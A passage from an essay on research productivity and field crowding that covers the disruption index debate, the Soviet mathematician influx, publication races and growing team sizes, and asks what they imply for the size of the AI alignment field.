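Chu and Evans accept that they cannot exclude other causes, and that a field may progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. In molecular biology, for example, a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The *Physics Today* editorial *It's all too much* (2021) concludes that popular methods papers don't explain the whole pattern in physics, because the most-cited papers in one leading journal report discoveries.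 One journal is weak evidence, and methods papers may explain more of the pattern in machine learning than in physics, because so many machine learning papers use the same few training methods and datasets.

### The disruption index

Chu and Evans's other results concern whether new papers replace older work or extend it. They use the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

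- i: papers that cite the new paper but none of its references
- j: papers that cite the new paper and at least one of its references
- k: papers that cite at least one of its references but not the new paper

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Suppose a paper on detecting deception in language models cites three earlier papers. Five later papers cite it but none of those three, two cite it together with the earlier work, and three cite only the earlier work. D is then (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. D runs from −1 to 1. A positive score counts as disruptive, on the assumption that people who stop citing the older work no longer need it. A negative score means the paper develops existing ideas.

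In practice, most disruption scores are close to zero. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports a median of about −0.0001 and positive scores for 38% of 42 million articles. Nobel Prize papers average 0.1, though Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. In Chu and Evans's data, a score of 0.0256 puts a paper in the top 5%.

| Papers a year in the field | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
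|---|---|---|---|
| Share with D above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share in the top 5% for D | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number in the top 5% for D | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The last row multiplies the share of highly disruptive papers by the size of the field. Larger fields still produce more of these papers, but each extra paper seems to contribute less. In the smallest field, about one paper in 11 is highly disruptive. A field with 100,000 papers a year has only 240 more highly disruptive papers than a field with 10,000, or one for every 375 extra papers. That would be a severe fall in marginal return if field size caused the pattern and the index measured new ideas.

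### Has science become less disruptive?

The index became famous when *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported that average scores had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century. The study computed the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database has lost the reference list of the deception paper, all seven papers that cite it appear not to cite its references, and its score jumps from 0.3 to 7/7 = 1. Holst and colleagues found about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in plotting software had hidden from the published histogram. When they dropped these papers, the decline in scores for scientific papers almost disappeared.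 From a similar, open database, they then took 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. Such errors are more common in old records, so average scores fall as record-keeping improves.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the open database was much worse than their own. About a fifth of the items they could match were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had correct references for 45 of them. After excluding papers that lacked references, Park and colleagues still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With the critics' regression model, they found a fall of 0.082 in the index, nearly as large as the gap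 between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

The percentile figure can mislead because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper far up or down the ranking. The regression result is stronger evidence. But both corrections deal only with papers that have no recorded references, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that papers with very few references also tend to get inflated scores. Records missing most of their references would therefore still distort the trend.

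Another objection applies even to perfect data. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) points out that reference lists have grown much longer, with the average article in *Nature* going from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Papers therefore cite much more older work, which raises k. If 93 papers instead of 3 cite only the deception paper's references, its score drops from 0.3 to 3/100 = 0.03, even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed. After adjusting for list length and other factors in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found almost no trend in the scores, with a slight rise after 2005.

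Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) answer in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that the steepest decline came before 1990, so a study starting in 1995 would miss it. The paper's five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk. They list 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. The count overstates the independent evidence, since many of the studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases. Some studies don't use citations, but much of that work concerns patents, consumer products and art rather than research papers.

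In August 2026 *Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues under a milder title, with the wording that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB, quotes one of them as saying that the result doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. Park and colleagues responded the same day in *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026). According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they again reported a large decline under the critics' model. Missing references clearly inflated some of the early scores, but the two groups still disagree about how much of the decline remains after correcting for them.

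By then researchers were debating whether the index measures disruption at all. Lin, Li and Wu had asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers, and the index scores mostly matched their choices. But in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) ranked countries by the share of their papers with a positive score, and Iraq and Nigeria came first with 57.5% and 56%, about twice China's share. They suggest this is because authors in small or poorly funded research systems have different referencing habits.

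Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested the standard index and seven alternatives on papers that had won prizes or other honours. They estimated that, on average, an honoured paper would outscore a randomly chosen ordinary one 47% of the time on the standard index, slightly worse than chance, and 95% of the time on a plain citation count. No index both beat chance on every set of honoured papers and added useful information to the citation count. Prizes are an imperfect test, since committees also honour work that consolidates a discovery. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, found negative scores for 107 of 511 Nobel papers and argue that this is what the index should show. For example, one of these papers confirmed in sodium atoms an effect that other physicists had just demonstrated in rubidium.

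### Which of Chu and Evans's results survive?

Four of their six predictions don't involve the disruption index. They concern the top papers' share of citations, the stability of the top 50, the odds that a new paper will join the top group, and how fast it does so. The results for these four don't depend on whether the index is valid, though the doubts about luck and age still apply. They are evidence about attention, so they can show that a new paper in a very large field is less likely to become widely known, but not that the field has fewer good ideas.

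The fall from 49% to 13% in the share of disruptive papers is much weaker evidence. It avoids one objection because it depends only on whether each score is above zero, and raising k from 3 to 93 shrinks the deception paper's score but leaves it positive. A longer reference list can still change the sign. Suppose the paper also cites a popular dataset, and so do three of the five papers that had cited it without citing any of its references. Then i falls to 2 and j rises to 5, which makes the score negative even though nobody thinks less of the paper.

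Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that the average disruption score turns negative at about 11 references. The score also falls as reference lists lengthen in citation networks they shuffled at random, where no real disruption exists. Lin, Yang and Wu dispute this, reporting no consistent trend with list length in 9.4 million journal articles.

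The apparent effect of field size may also be an effect of time. One of the studies that Wu and colleagues list finds that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Chu and Evans link almost the same fall to field size, but the test of size against time in their supplement doesn't cover disruption. In an earlier version of the citation inflation paper, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) predict that anything that grows over time will appear correlated with falling disruption. Field size grows over time, so Chu and Evans's figures of 49% and 13% are poor evidence that crowding suppresses new ideas.

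### Which field size matters for alignment?

Three machine learning conferences accept about 1,000 alignment papers a year, which puts alignment at the low end of Chu and Evans's range of field sizes. In fields that small, the list of top papers changes a lot from year to year. But the same conferences accept about 12,000 papers a year in total, and alignment papers compete with the rest for reviewers and readers.

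The relevant size of a field is the number of papers its intended readers choose among. A paper that exposes a flaw in a test for deception is mainly for other alignment researchers, so 1,000 may be about right. A safer training method does little good until engineers at AI companies use it, and they have all of machine learning to follow. Much alignment research is meant to change how companies build models, so the larger figure is probably the better guide there. Both figures leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, which also take time to read.

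Chu and Evans's data cannot settle the matter, because the Web of Science has a single subject for artificial intelligence, which would include alignment. They considered whether progress now happens in smaller specialities, but said they lacked a precise enough way to sort papers into them on a large scale. A direct check would be to measure what share of the references in alignment papers go to other alignment papers. If most do, alignment has its own audience and the smaller number is more appropriate, at least for work aimed at that audience.

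The effect of field size is smaller than the raw figures suggest. Going from 1,000 to 12,000 papers would raise the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by about 0.26 on the raw comparison, but by only about 0.1 after accounting for time and subject. Artificial intelligence also does not clearly fit the theory. Wu and colleagues list one study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when the field was growing rapidly, and another that found AI patents became less disruptive.

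If attention does run short in some part of alignment, the effect of adding a researcher depends on what they do, which a headcount doesn't measure. A researcher who proposes yet another method for detecting deception gives everyone else another paper to read. Testing the existing methods and showing which ones work would instead save others time, and may draw attention to a good method they had overlooked.

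## What happens to researchers when many others enter their field?

Researchers usually enter a field because it looks promising, which makes it hard to measure how their arrival affects the people already there. Suppose a new method doubles what each person in an area can find in a year, and the area grows from 50 people to 150 in response. Output per person may well rise even if the newcomers get in each other's way, because the method's benefit outweighs the harm from crowding. When an area runs out of promising problems and people leave, output per person may fall even though those who stay face less crowding. Comparing large fields with small ones, or following one field as it grows, mixes the effect of crowding with the effect of how promising the field is.

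Economists study the effects of new entrants through natural experiments, events that change the number of people in a field for reasons unrelated to its promise. The collapse of the Soviet Union was one, because it brought hundreds of mathematicians to the United States within a few years. Many American mathematicians did worse as a result, and the country's total output of mathematics hardly grew. But much of the harm seems to have come from a shortage of university posts, which doesn't mean that too few theorems were left to prove.

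### The Soviet mathematicians

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened their letters and required special permission for any paper published abroad. Each side built on the work of its own leading figures, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American one on statistics.

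*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) estimates that 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse and that 336 of them settled in the United States. They increased the number of active mathematicians there by only about 1%, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans already there. They mostly kept to their old subjects. Émigrés came to write about 12% of US papers in the ten fields most characteristic of Soviet mathematics, and less than 4% in the ten most characteristic of American mathematics.

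Almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with this competition in mind. Borjas and Doran measure each American's exposure by correlating the mix of fields in that person's papers before 1990 with the Soviet mix. A score of 1 means the two mixes match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. They then compare how output changed after 1992 for mathematicians with different scores, controlling for experience and for lasting differences between individuals.

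Raising a mathematician's score from 0 to 1 reduced their output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as around a third. That is too high for a typical mathematician, because hardly anyone's work matched the Soviet mix perfectly. The influx hurt a minority badly but barely changed most people's output. Among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest score was 0.63, and the average score among Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09. At 0.09, the loss is about 0.2 papers over the whole period, or 3%.

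After 1992, the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations. The least exposed quarter saw no clear change. Exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the decline, although they didn't produce more top papers than before. But émigrés may have picked coauthors who would have done well anyway.

Mathematicians with less than ten years' experience fared worst. Among them, the rate at which people stopped publishing was three times as high at a score of 1 as at 0. Among more experienced mathematicians, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It is unclear from the data whether those who stopped publishing had given up research or could no longer get it published.

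An exposure score of 1 instead of 0 also raised a mathematician's chance of changing employers by 17 percentage points. Borjas and Doran report that people who left a university that hired an émigré went to institutions with 91% fewer papers on average. I put little weight on that figure because émigrés often went to elite departments, and most people who leave an elite department end up somewhere smaller, regardless of whom it hires next. Among those who moved, a higher exposure score had no clear effect on the size of the drop.

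The influx also affected students. Those with an émigré adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, while those whose American adviser had a Soviet-style research record did worse after 1992 than similar students had before. Only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser, and Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the net effect on the average student was slightly negative.

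### Did American mathematics grow?

These comparisons show which researchers lost ground relative to others. To find out whether the country gained, Borjas and Doran estimate how many papers Americans would have published without the influx and compare that number with the total published by Americans and émigrés.

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
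| Americans, actual | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Change in total | −236 | +284 |
| Standard error | 190 | 167 |

Neither change is clearly different from zero. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled the gap left by the Americans they displaced, without adding much to the total. Citations also rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

The table also shows that a newcomer's own output can differ widely from their marginal return. In the longer period the émigrés wrote 432 papers a year, but the total rose by 284, about two thirds as many. In the shorter period they wrote 371 a year and the total fell. The standard errors are so large that the true increase over the longer period could be anything from zero to more than the émigrés' own output.

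Both predictions rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The one for 1992–1999 extends each mathematician's earlier career path, so anything else that changed in the 1990s counts as an effect of the influx. It was far off even for the least exposed quarter, who published 1,253 papers a year rather than the predicted 901. The longer prediction assumes that an American with no overlap lost nothing. The true loss was larger if the émigrés made jobs harder to get in every field, and smaller if their ideas helped everyone.

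Paper counts also don't measure what a mathematician can learn from someone with different training. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told *The New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew of work that could help.

### When newcomers help and when they harm

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, use a short model to separate the benefit of new ideas from the competition for resources:

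Y = I^φ × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of mathematics and L is the number of mathematicians. K is what they need to work, such as faculty posts and computing resources, and α measures how strongly output depends on it. I is the stock of ideas, which the model assumes grows in proportion to the number of mathematicians. The exponent φ represents the spillover, the benefit each person gets from having more colleagues with ideas. It differs from the φ in the idea production function, which describes how all past discoveries affect researchers today.

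Differentiating with respect to L, with the stock of ideas held constant, gives a mathematician's marginal product, (1−α) × I^φ × K^α × L^(−α). If the number of mathematicians then grows by a small percentage m, and ideas grow with it, the marginal product changes by

- (φ − α) × m if posts and equipment stay fixed
- φ × m if posts and equipment also grow by m

Suppose α is 0.4, φ is 0.1 and the workforce grows by 10%. With fixed resources, each person's marginal product falls by about 3%. If resources also grow by 10%, it rises by about 1%, even though the newcomers and their ideas are the same.

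This is another reason λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, may be below 1 in studies that count only people. If K is fixed, total output in the model grows as L^(1 − α + φ), so λ would be 0.7 in the example even if no researchers duplicated each other's work. If K grew in proportion to L, λ would be 1.1. A low λ can therefore result from duplication or from a workforce that grew faster than its resources.

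American mathematics in the 1990s had nearly fixed resources. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. In the 82 highest-ranked departments, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all of them refused. If a department with a fixed number of posts hires an émigré, somebody else goes without a job, even if there is plenty of mathematics left to do.

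Several results fit the explanation that there were too few posts. Young people without tenure suffered most. At universities that hired an émigré, mathematicians who first published after 1980 were about 10 percentage points more likely to move than their peers elsewhere, while longer-established ones were no more likely to move. Overlap with Soviet research made the longer-established group change employers more often, but only by about half as much as the younger group. The losses were also no smaller after 2000 than in the 1990s, which is less surprising if universities never created more posts.

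Journal space seems to have mattered too. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published mainly in journals they shared with other countries. Émigrés living anywhere can compete for pages in those journals. But the clearest pattern comes from only ten countries, and Israel doesn't fit it well. Émigrés there equalled 12% of the existing mathematicians, eight times the American share. The estimated loss was still smaller than in the United States, although the estimate was very imprecise.

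### Leaving a crowded field

More posts for mathematics as a whole would not have helped every field equally. In the model, an uneven inflow changes the marginal product in one field relative to another by

(local spillover − 1/σ) × difference in inflow

The local spillover is the benefit that people get from new ideas in their own field. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work in one field can replace work in another. If σ is low, each extra result in a field soon becomes worth less compared with results elsewhere. Suppose the local spillover is 0.1 and σ is 4, and one field grows by 10% while another grows by 2%. The marginal product in the faster-growing field then falls by 1.2% relative to the other ((0.1 − 1/4) × 8%). The formula doesn't include resources (K), so the gap remains even if they grow as fast as the workforce.

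The model's prediction about movement between fields doesn't depend on counting papers. Because changing fields is difficult, researchers should leave a field that receives many newcomers only if the loss from competition exceeds the gain from new ideas by enough to justify the difficulty of moving. If the gain exceeds the loss by that much, researchers from other fields should move in.

Borjas and Doran found that after the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians moved out of the ten subjects that had been most popular there. Among those whose first paper was in one of these subjects, the share of later papers in other subjects rose from 30–35% before the collapse to about 50% by 2005. Mathematicians who had started elsewhere did not move towards these subjects. New researchers avoided them too, and the share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was in one of them fell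 from 33% in 1989 to about 22% by 2007.

Part of this was a worldwide trend. After controls, the chance that a Soviet-style mathematician published outside those subjects rose by about 12.5 percentage points in the United States and by 9.4 points in the rest of the world, where the influx was smaller relative to the workforce. Some of the 9.4 points may be an effect of the Soviet collapse, since émigrés and mathematicians still in Russia could compete with people everywhere for journal space, and some may reflect a change in fashion. The extra 3 points in the United States are the firmest evidence that the newcomers pushed others out.

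The most productive mathematicians, roughly the top 1% by papers per year, mostly stayed, and the influx had little or no effect on their chance of leaving. They could change fields with less delay than others, so Borjas and Doran think they gained enough from the newcomers' ideas to make up for the competition. An average researcher and an excellent one may therefore need different advice about the same crowded field.

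Mathematicians who changed subjects after 1992 had longer gaps between papers than those who changed earlier. Before 1992, a Soviet-style mathematician's first paper in an American-style subject came 2.3 years after their previous paper. Afterwards the gap was 5.1 years. For people going the other way, it rose from 2.2 to 3.4 years. Learning a new subject could have caused the delay, or people who had already gone years without publishing may have been more likely to give up on their old field. Borjas and Doran can't separate the two explanations. Other studies have found that researchers' impact also drops when they move far from their earlier work.

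The moves show where mathematicians expected to do better for themselves, which may not be where they would add most to mathematics, because people choosing a subject have little reason to consider how their choice helps or hurts others.

### Racing to publish

More competitors can also change how people do the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which gives a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

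The promising proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Promising proteins might just be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide range of structures. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, and have less reason to race. The quality of their work was also lower for promising proteins, but by much less. The drop in quality was 0.4 standard deviations larger at other labs, so competition probably explains more than half of the original gap.

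A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing said they would submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group's score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers, though everyone surveyed was describing what they would do in an imagined case.

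Other teams eventually fixed most of the poor structures by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Careful work the first time could have saved most of that money. Counting papers would not reveal the waste, because teams that lose a race usually publish anyway. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, so a race usually produces two papers on the same protein.

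Hill and Stein expect racing to do the most damage where researchers agree on which problems matter, coming second carries a real penalty, and quality depends on steady effort. Parts of alignment probably meet these conditions. For example, when a new model appears, several teams may want to be the first to test whether it deceives its users. A rushed test could do more harm than a rushed protein structure if a company relies on the result before anyone replicates it.

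### When a leading researcher dies

A field can also discourage newcomers when it still has room for them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, defined by the content of articles, with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

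After a scientist died, their former coauthors published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. Most of the new work came from people outside the subfield, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. It drew on different earlier research and was unusually likely to become highly cited.

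The dead scientists had seldom controlled grants or journals directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure in that person's own field. Fewer outsiders entered where the scientist's former collaborators could still limit access to funding or journals. A small headcount in such a subfield doesn't mean there is little left to find, and its members may not be the best judges of whether it has room for more researchers. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from the life sciences, so the results are at most a hint about alignment.

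### What is scarce in alignment?

The Soviet case would be a poor guide to alignment if jobs, equipment and places to publish grew along with the number of researchers. Journal space is the least concern because researchers can post papers online, though they still compete for readers. Jobs, mentors, computing power and access to the most advanced models matter more, and each responds differently as the field grows.

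How much a new researcher adds by taking a job or grant depends on whether funding grows with the number of good applicants. If a company has twenty posts for alignment researchers, a new hire adds only the difference between their work and what the person they displaced would have done in the post, plus the value, or minus the harm, of what that person does instead. If a foundation funds every project above a certain standard, a good applicant displaces nobody. The same person can therefore have a low marginal return in one part of the field and a high one in another.

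Mentors can become scarce even when money is plentiful, because it takes years to train one. Suppose people can supervise others after three years in the field, and nobody leaves. If the field doubles every three years, half its members can supervise, and each has one junior colleague. If it doubles every year, only one in eight can, and each has seven. The shortage comes from fast growth rather than size, so it eases when growth slows. Waldinger's research on Nazi Germany, which Borjas and Doran describe, suggests that mentors matter more than prominent colleagues. After star scientists left the country, their doctoral students who stayed did worse, but their colleagues who stayed did not.

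An independent researcher with a large enough grant can buy computing power and take little from anyone else, but a team inside a company usually has to work within an allocation. If ten people share 1,000 chips and an eleventh joins, each person's share falls from 100 to about 91. How much that matters depends on α. Someone who trains large models will notice the loss, while someone who works mainly on theory may not.

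Some forms of access to advanced models don't run out. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), any number of people can download and study them without reducing what is available to others. The same is true of published datasets and software tools. Access to a company's unreleased model is more limited, because staff have to arrange and supervise it and can do so for only a few outsiders at a time. An area that can do its work on public models can therefore take in more researchers before they start to hinder each other.

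A funder could check for these shortages by tracking the number of good applicants per post, juniors per mentor and computing power per researcher as an area grows. If these figures worsen, more money for posts or computing may do more good than recruiting another person. An experienced researcher may add more by supervising four newcomers who would otherwise have no mentor than by doing one more project of their own.

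## What do larger teams and longer training say about a field?

A shortage of mentors does more harm when newcomers need years of supervision rather than a few months, and how long they need depends partly on how much is already known in the field. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who introduced the idea production function) argues that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. If he is right, a rise in researchers' ages and longer author lists could be signs that an area has matured and that each extra person adds less. Ages and team sizes have both risen across science, but these increases have other causes too, and in AI those causes make team size a poor sign of crowding.

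### The burden of knowledge

*As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones, 2010) begins with the fact that nobody is born at the research frontier, the point at which a newcomer knows enough to contribute something new. Every discovery that later work depends on adds to what the next newcomer has to learn. Researchers published 941,000 journal articles in 2006, and the yearly number had been doubling about every 13 years. If researchers read only as many articles as their predecessors did, the share of the literature each one knows halves about every 13 years. Articles are a crude measure of knowledge, since many repeat or correct earlier ones.

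Newcomers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also learn a narrower part of the field, but then they need collaborators for problems that span two specialities.

Suppose a career lasts 40 years, including training, and a trained researcher working alone produces one result a year. A career with 5 years of training yields 35 results, and one with 11 years yields 29, or 17% fewer. If each result also takes two people a year to produce, the longer-trained researchers average 14.5 results per person.

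Both this burden and depletion lower φ, the exponent on past discoveries in the idea production function. But in the example, the remaining discoveries are as easy as ever for someone with the right training, so better textbooks, courses and software would raise output. They would help much less in an area where the easy discoveries have already been made.

### Are researchers starting later?

Jones measured how quickly ages rose in several groups. The controls in the last column include field and, depending on the group, the person's country or type of employer.

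| Group and milestone | Period | Rise in average age, years per century | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize winners, prize-winning work | 1873–1998 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Great inventors, main breakthrough | 1900–1991 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| US patent holders, first patent | 1985–1999 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Nobel Prize winners, highest degree | 1858–1990 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The patent data cover only 15 years, in which the average age rose by about one year, so the figure per century is an extrapolation. For the Nobel winners and great inventors, about half the rise came from the aging of the population of scientists and inventors. The rest came from a fall in major achievements by people in their twenties and early thirties. Jones estimates that the most productive age was about eight years higher in 2000 than in 1900.

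Training can also lengthen when the amount to learn hasn't grown. If universities have too few permanent posts, as American mathematics departments did in the 1990s, young researchers may spend extra years in temporary jobs, building up publications. Competition for jobs probably explains some of the trend in universities, but it fits the patent holders less well. Many of them work for companies, and the age at first patent rose just as fast after Jones controlled for the type of organisation that owned the patent.

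Jones also looked at people whose early careers were interrupted by the two world wars. They finished their education and made their major discoveries late, so they seem to have made up the lost training instead of skipping it. I think this is only weak evidence for the burden of knowledge, because the same delay would occur if people needed a degree only to get a research job.

The history of physics is better evidence. Physicists developed quantum mechanics between 1900 and 1927, and much of the older theory became less useful for new work. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that Nobel-winning physicists finished their doctorates and did their best work at younger ages during this period. These ages reached their lowest point in the late 1920s and then rose again, while in the other fields they rose throughout. We would expect this if the amount of necessary knowledge determines how long training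 takes, although it is a single episode.

According to Scientific American, Jones and Weinberg also explain the ageing by a shift in science from theoretical work, in which young people do better, towards experiments. An alignment area that moved from mathematical arguments to large experiments might show the same ageing whether or not it had become more crowded.

Even if the burden of knowledge caused the whole delay, the direct loss would be six to eight years, or 15–20% of a 40-year career. That can explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall in US research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If the burden of knowledge explains much more of the fall, it would have to be mainly by making people specialise and work in teams.

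### Why have teams grown?

The average number of authors on a paper, or inventors on a patent, has risen by 15–20% a decade. Jones summarises data on about 20 million articles published since 1955 and 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields of science and engineering, all 54 in the social sciences and all 36 categories of patents. By 2005, more than 80% of science and engineering papers had more than one author.

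Inventors also seem to have become more specialised. Those who worked alone became less likely to switch technologies between patents, while teams switched as often as before. The decline was only a few percentage points, on a chart that runs from 51% to 57%, though Jones calls it sharp. He also reports that, within the same period, areas with more accumulated knowledge have larger teams and narrower specialists. Email and cheap travel made collaboration easier over time, but they were available in every area, so they probably don't explain these differences.

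Growth of 15–20% a decade doubles the number of authors per paper in four to five decades. Output per researcher would then halve if researchers were still named on the same number of papers and each paper were worth as much as before. But people who share the work may each finish more papers, and the papers may be better. Science and engineering papers published between 1995 and 2005 received an average of 11.95 citations if written by a team and 4.55 if written by one author. The team papers were also about four times as likely to receive at least 100 citations.

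These figures don't show that joining a team makes a researcher more productive. A three-person team with 11.95 citations has about 4 per author, fewer than the solo author has. We can't say which arrangement produces more without knowing how much time each person spent on the paper. A paper with more authors also has more people to present it and cite it later.

Much of the evidence for the popular claim that small teams open up new directions while large teams develop them relies on the disputed disruption index. Huang and Xie conclude from the index that large teams are more disruptive, while Lin, Yang and Wu conclude that large teams mostly develop existing work. I wouldn't advise an alignment group to split up or merge based on either result.

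### A test using Soviet mathematics

Teams may be growing because of the burden of knowledge, but also because communication is cheaper, equipment is more expensive, and rules about who counts as an author are looser. Researchers who need many publications may also join several projects to spread their risk. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) tried to isolate the effect of knowledge by using the collapse of the Soviet Union, which opened Soviet mathematics to foreigners and suddenly gave them much more to learn in some subfields than in others.

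Agrawal and colleagues compared papers from the 20 years before 1990 with those from the 20 years after. They left out papers with Soviet authors, so émigrés joining American teams couldn't produce the result directly.

| Average authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields with much Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Subfields with little Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

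Teams grew about 8% more in subfields with much Soviet work than in other subfields (1.33/1.23 ≈ 1.08), and a fuller statistical comparison gives the same figure. The gap appeared only after 1990. Mathematicians in those subfields also began citing Soviet papers more and publishing in a narrower range of subjects than their colleagues elsewhere.

Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in journals local to Japan, where few émigrés went. This makes it unlikely that the cause was competition with émigrés for local jobs, which might have led people to team up to publish more. Japanese mathematicians do still compete internationally, however.

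The evidence on specialisation is less convincing because Borjas and Doran found that researchers moved out of Soviet-dominated subjects. If those who left had broader interests, those who remained would look more specialised even if nobody had changed their habits.

Based on the study, I think new knowledge probably leads to larger teams. But teams also grew by 23% where there was little Soviet work to absorb, so most of the increase came from the ordinary growth of knowledge or from something else. Teams in an area can therefore grow a lot without any unusual change in how much their members need to know.

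### When old knowledge stops mattering

The burden of knowledge grows only if newcomers have to learn what their predecessors learned. Before about 2012, people who built image recognition systems spent years learning how to design visual features for programs to look for. Neural networks then learned better features directly from examples, so newcomers could skip most of the older craft and reach the frontier sooner, even though the field's total knowledge had grown.

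Historians of science can list similar cases. Eric Gilliam once accepted the burden-of-knowledge hypothesis but now calls it "flimsy" from a historical perspective in *FreakTakes*, which seems too strong. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's because it remains a good approximation in most situations. Someone proposing a new theory also usually has to master the old one to show that the new one is better, so the shortcut mainly benefits people who arrive later. And in physics, the path to the research frontier lengthened again after the 1920s.

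Tools can reduce what a researcher has to learn without making any knowledge obsolete. Someone can train a neural network with a few lines of code, without knowing how the chips work, because other specialists have built their knowledge into the hardware and software. Here specialisation makes research easier for everyone who uses the tools, and they don't need the toolmakers on their team.

A new kind of AI model could either reduce or preserve experienced alignment researchers' advantage over newcomers. If a method for detecting deception works only on one model design, a new design makes expertise in that method less valuable and lets newcomers catch up. The new design also raises new questions, so earlier work may be a poor guide to how depleted the area is. If the same principles apply to both designs, experienced researchers keep their advantage.

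### Author lists in AI

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted the authors listed on AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference. They collected 12,520 papers from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025, and used a language model to sort them by the authors' institutions.

| Authors' institutions | Average authors, 2021 | Average authors, 2025 | Rise |
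|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 3.97 | 5.00 | 26% |
| Companies only | 4.48 | 6.95 | 55% |
| Academic and companies | 5.34 | 6.38 | 19% |
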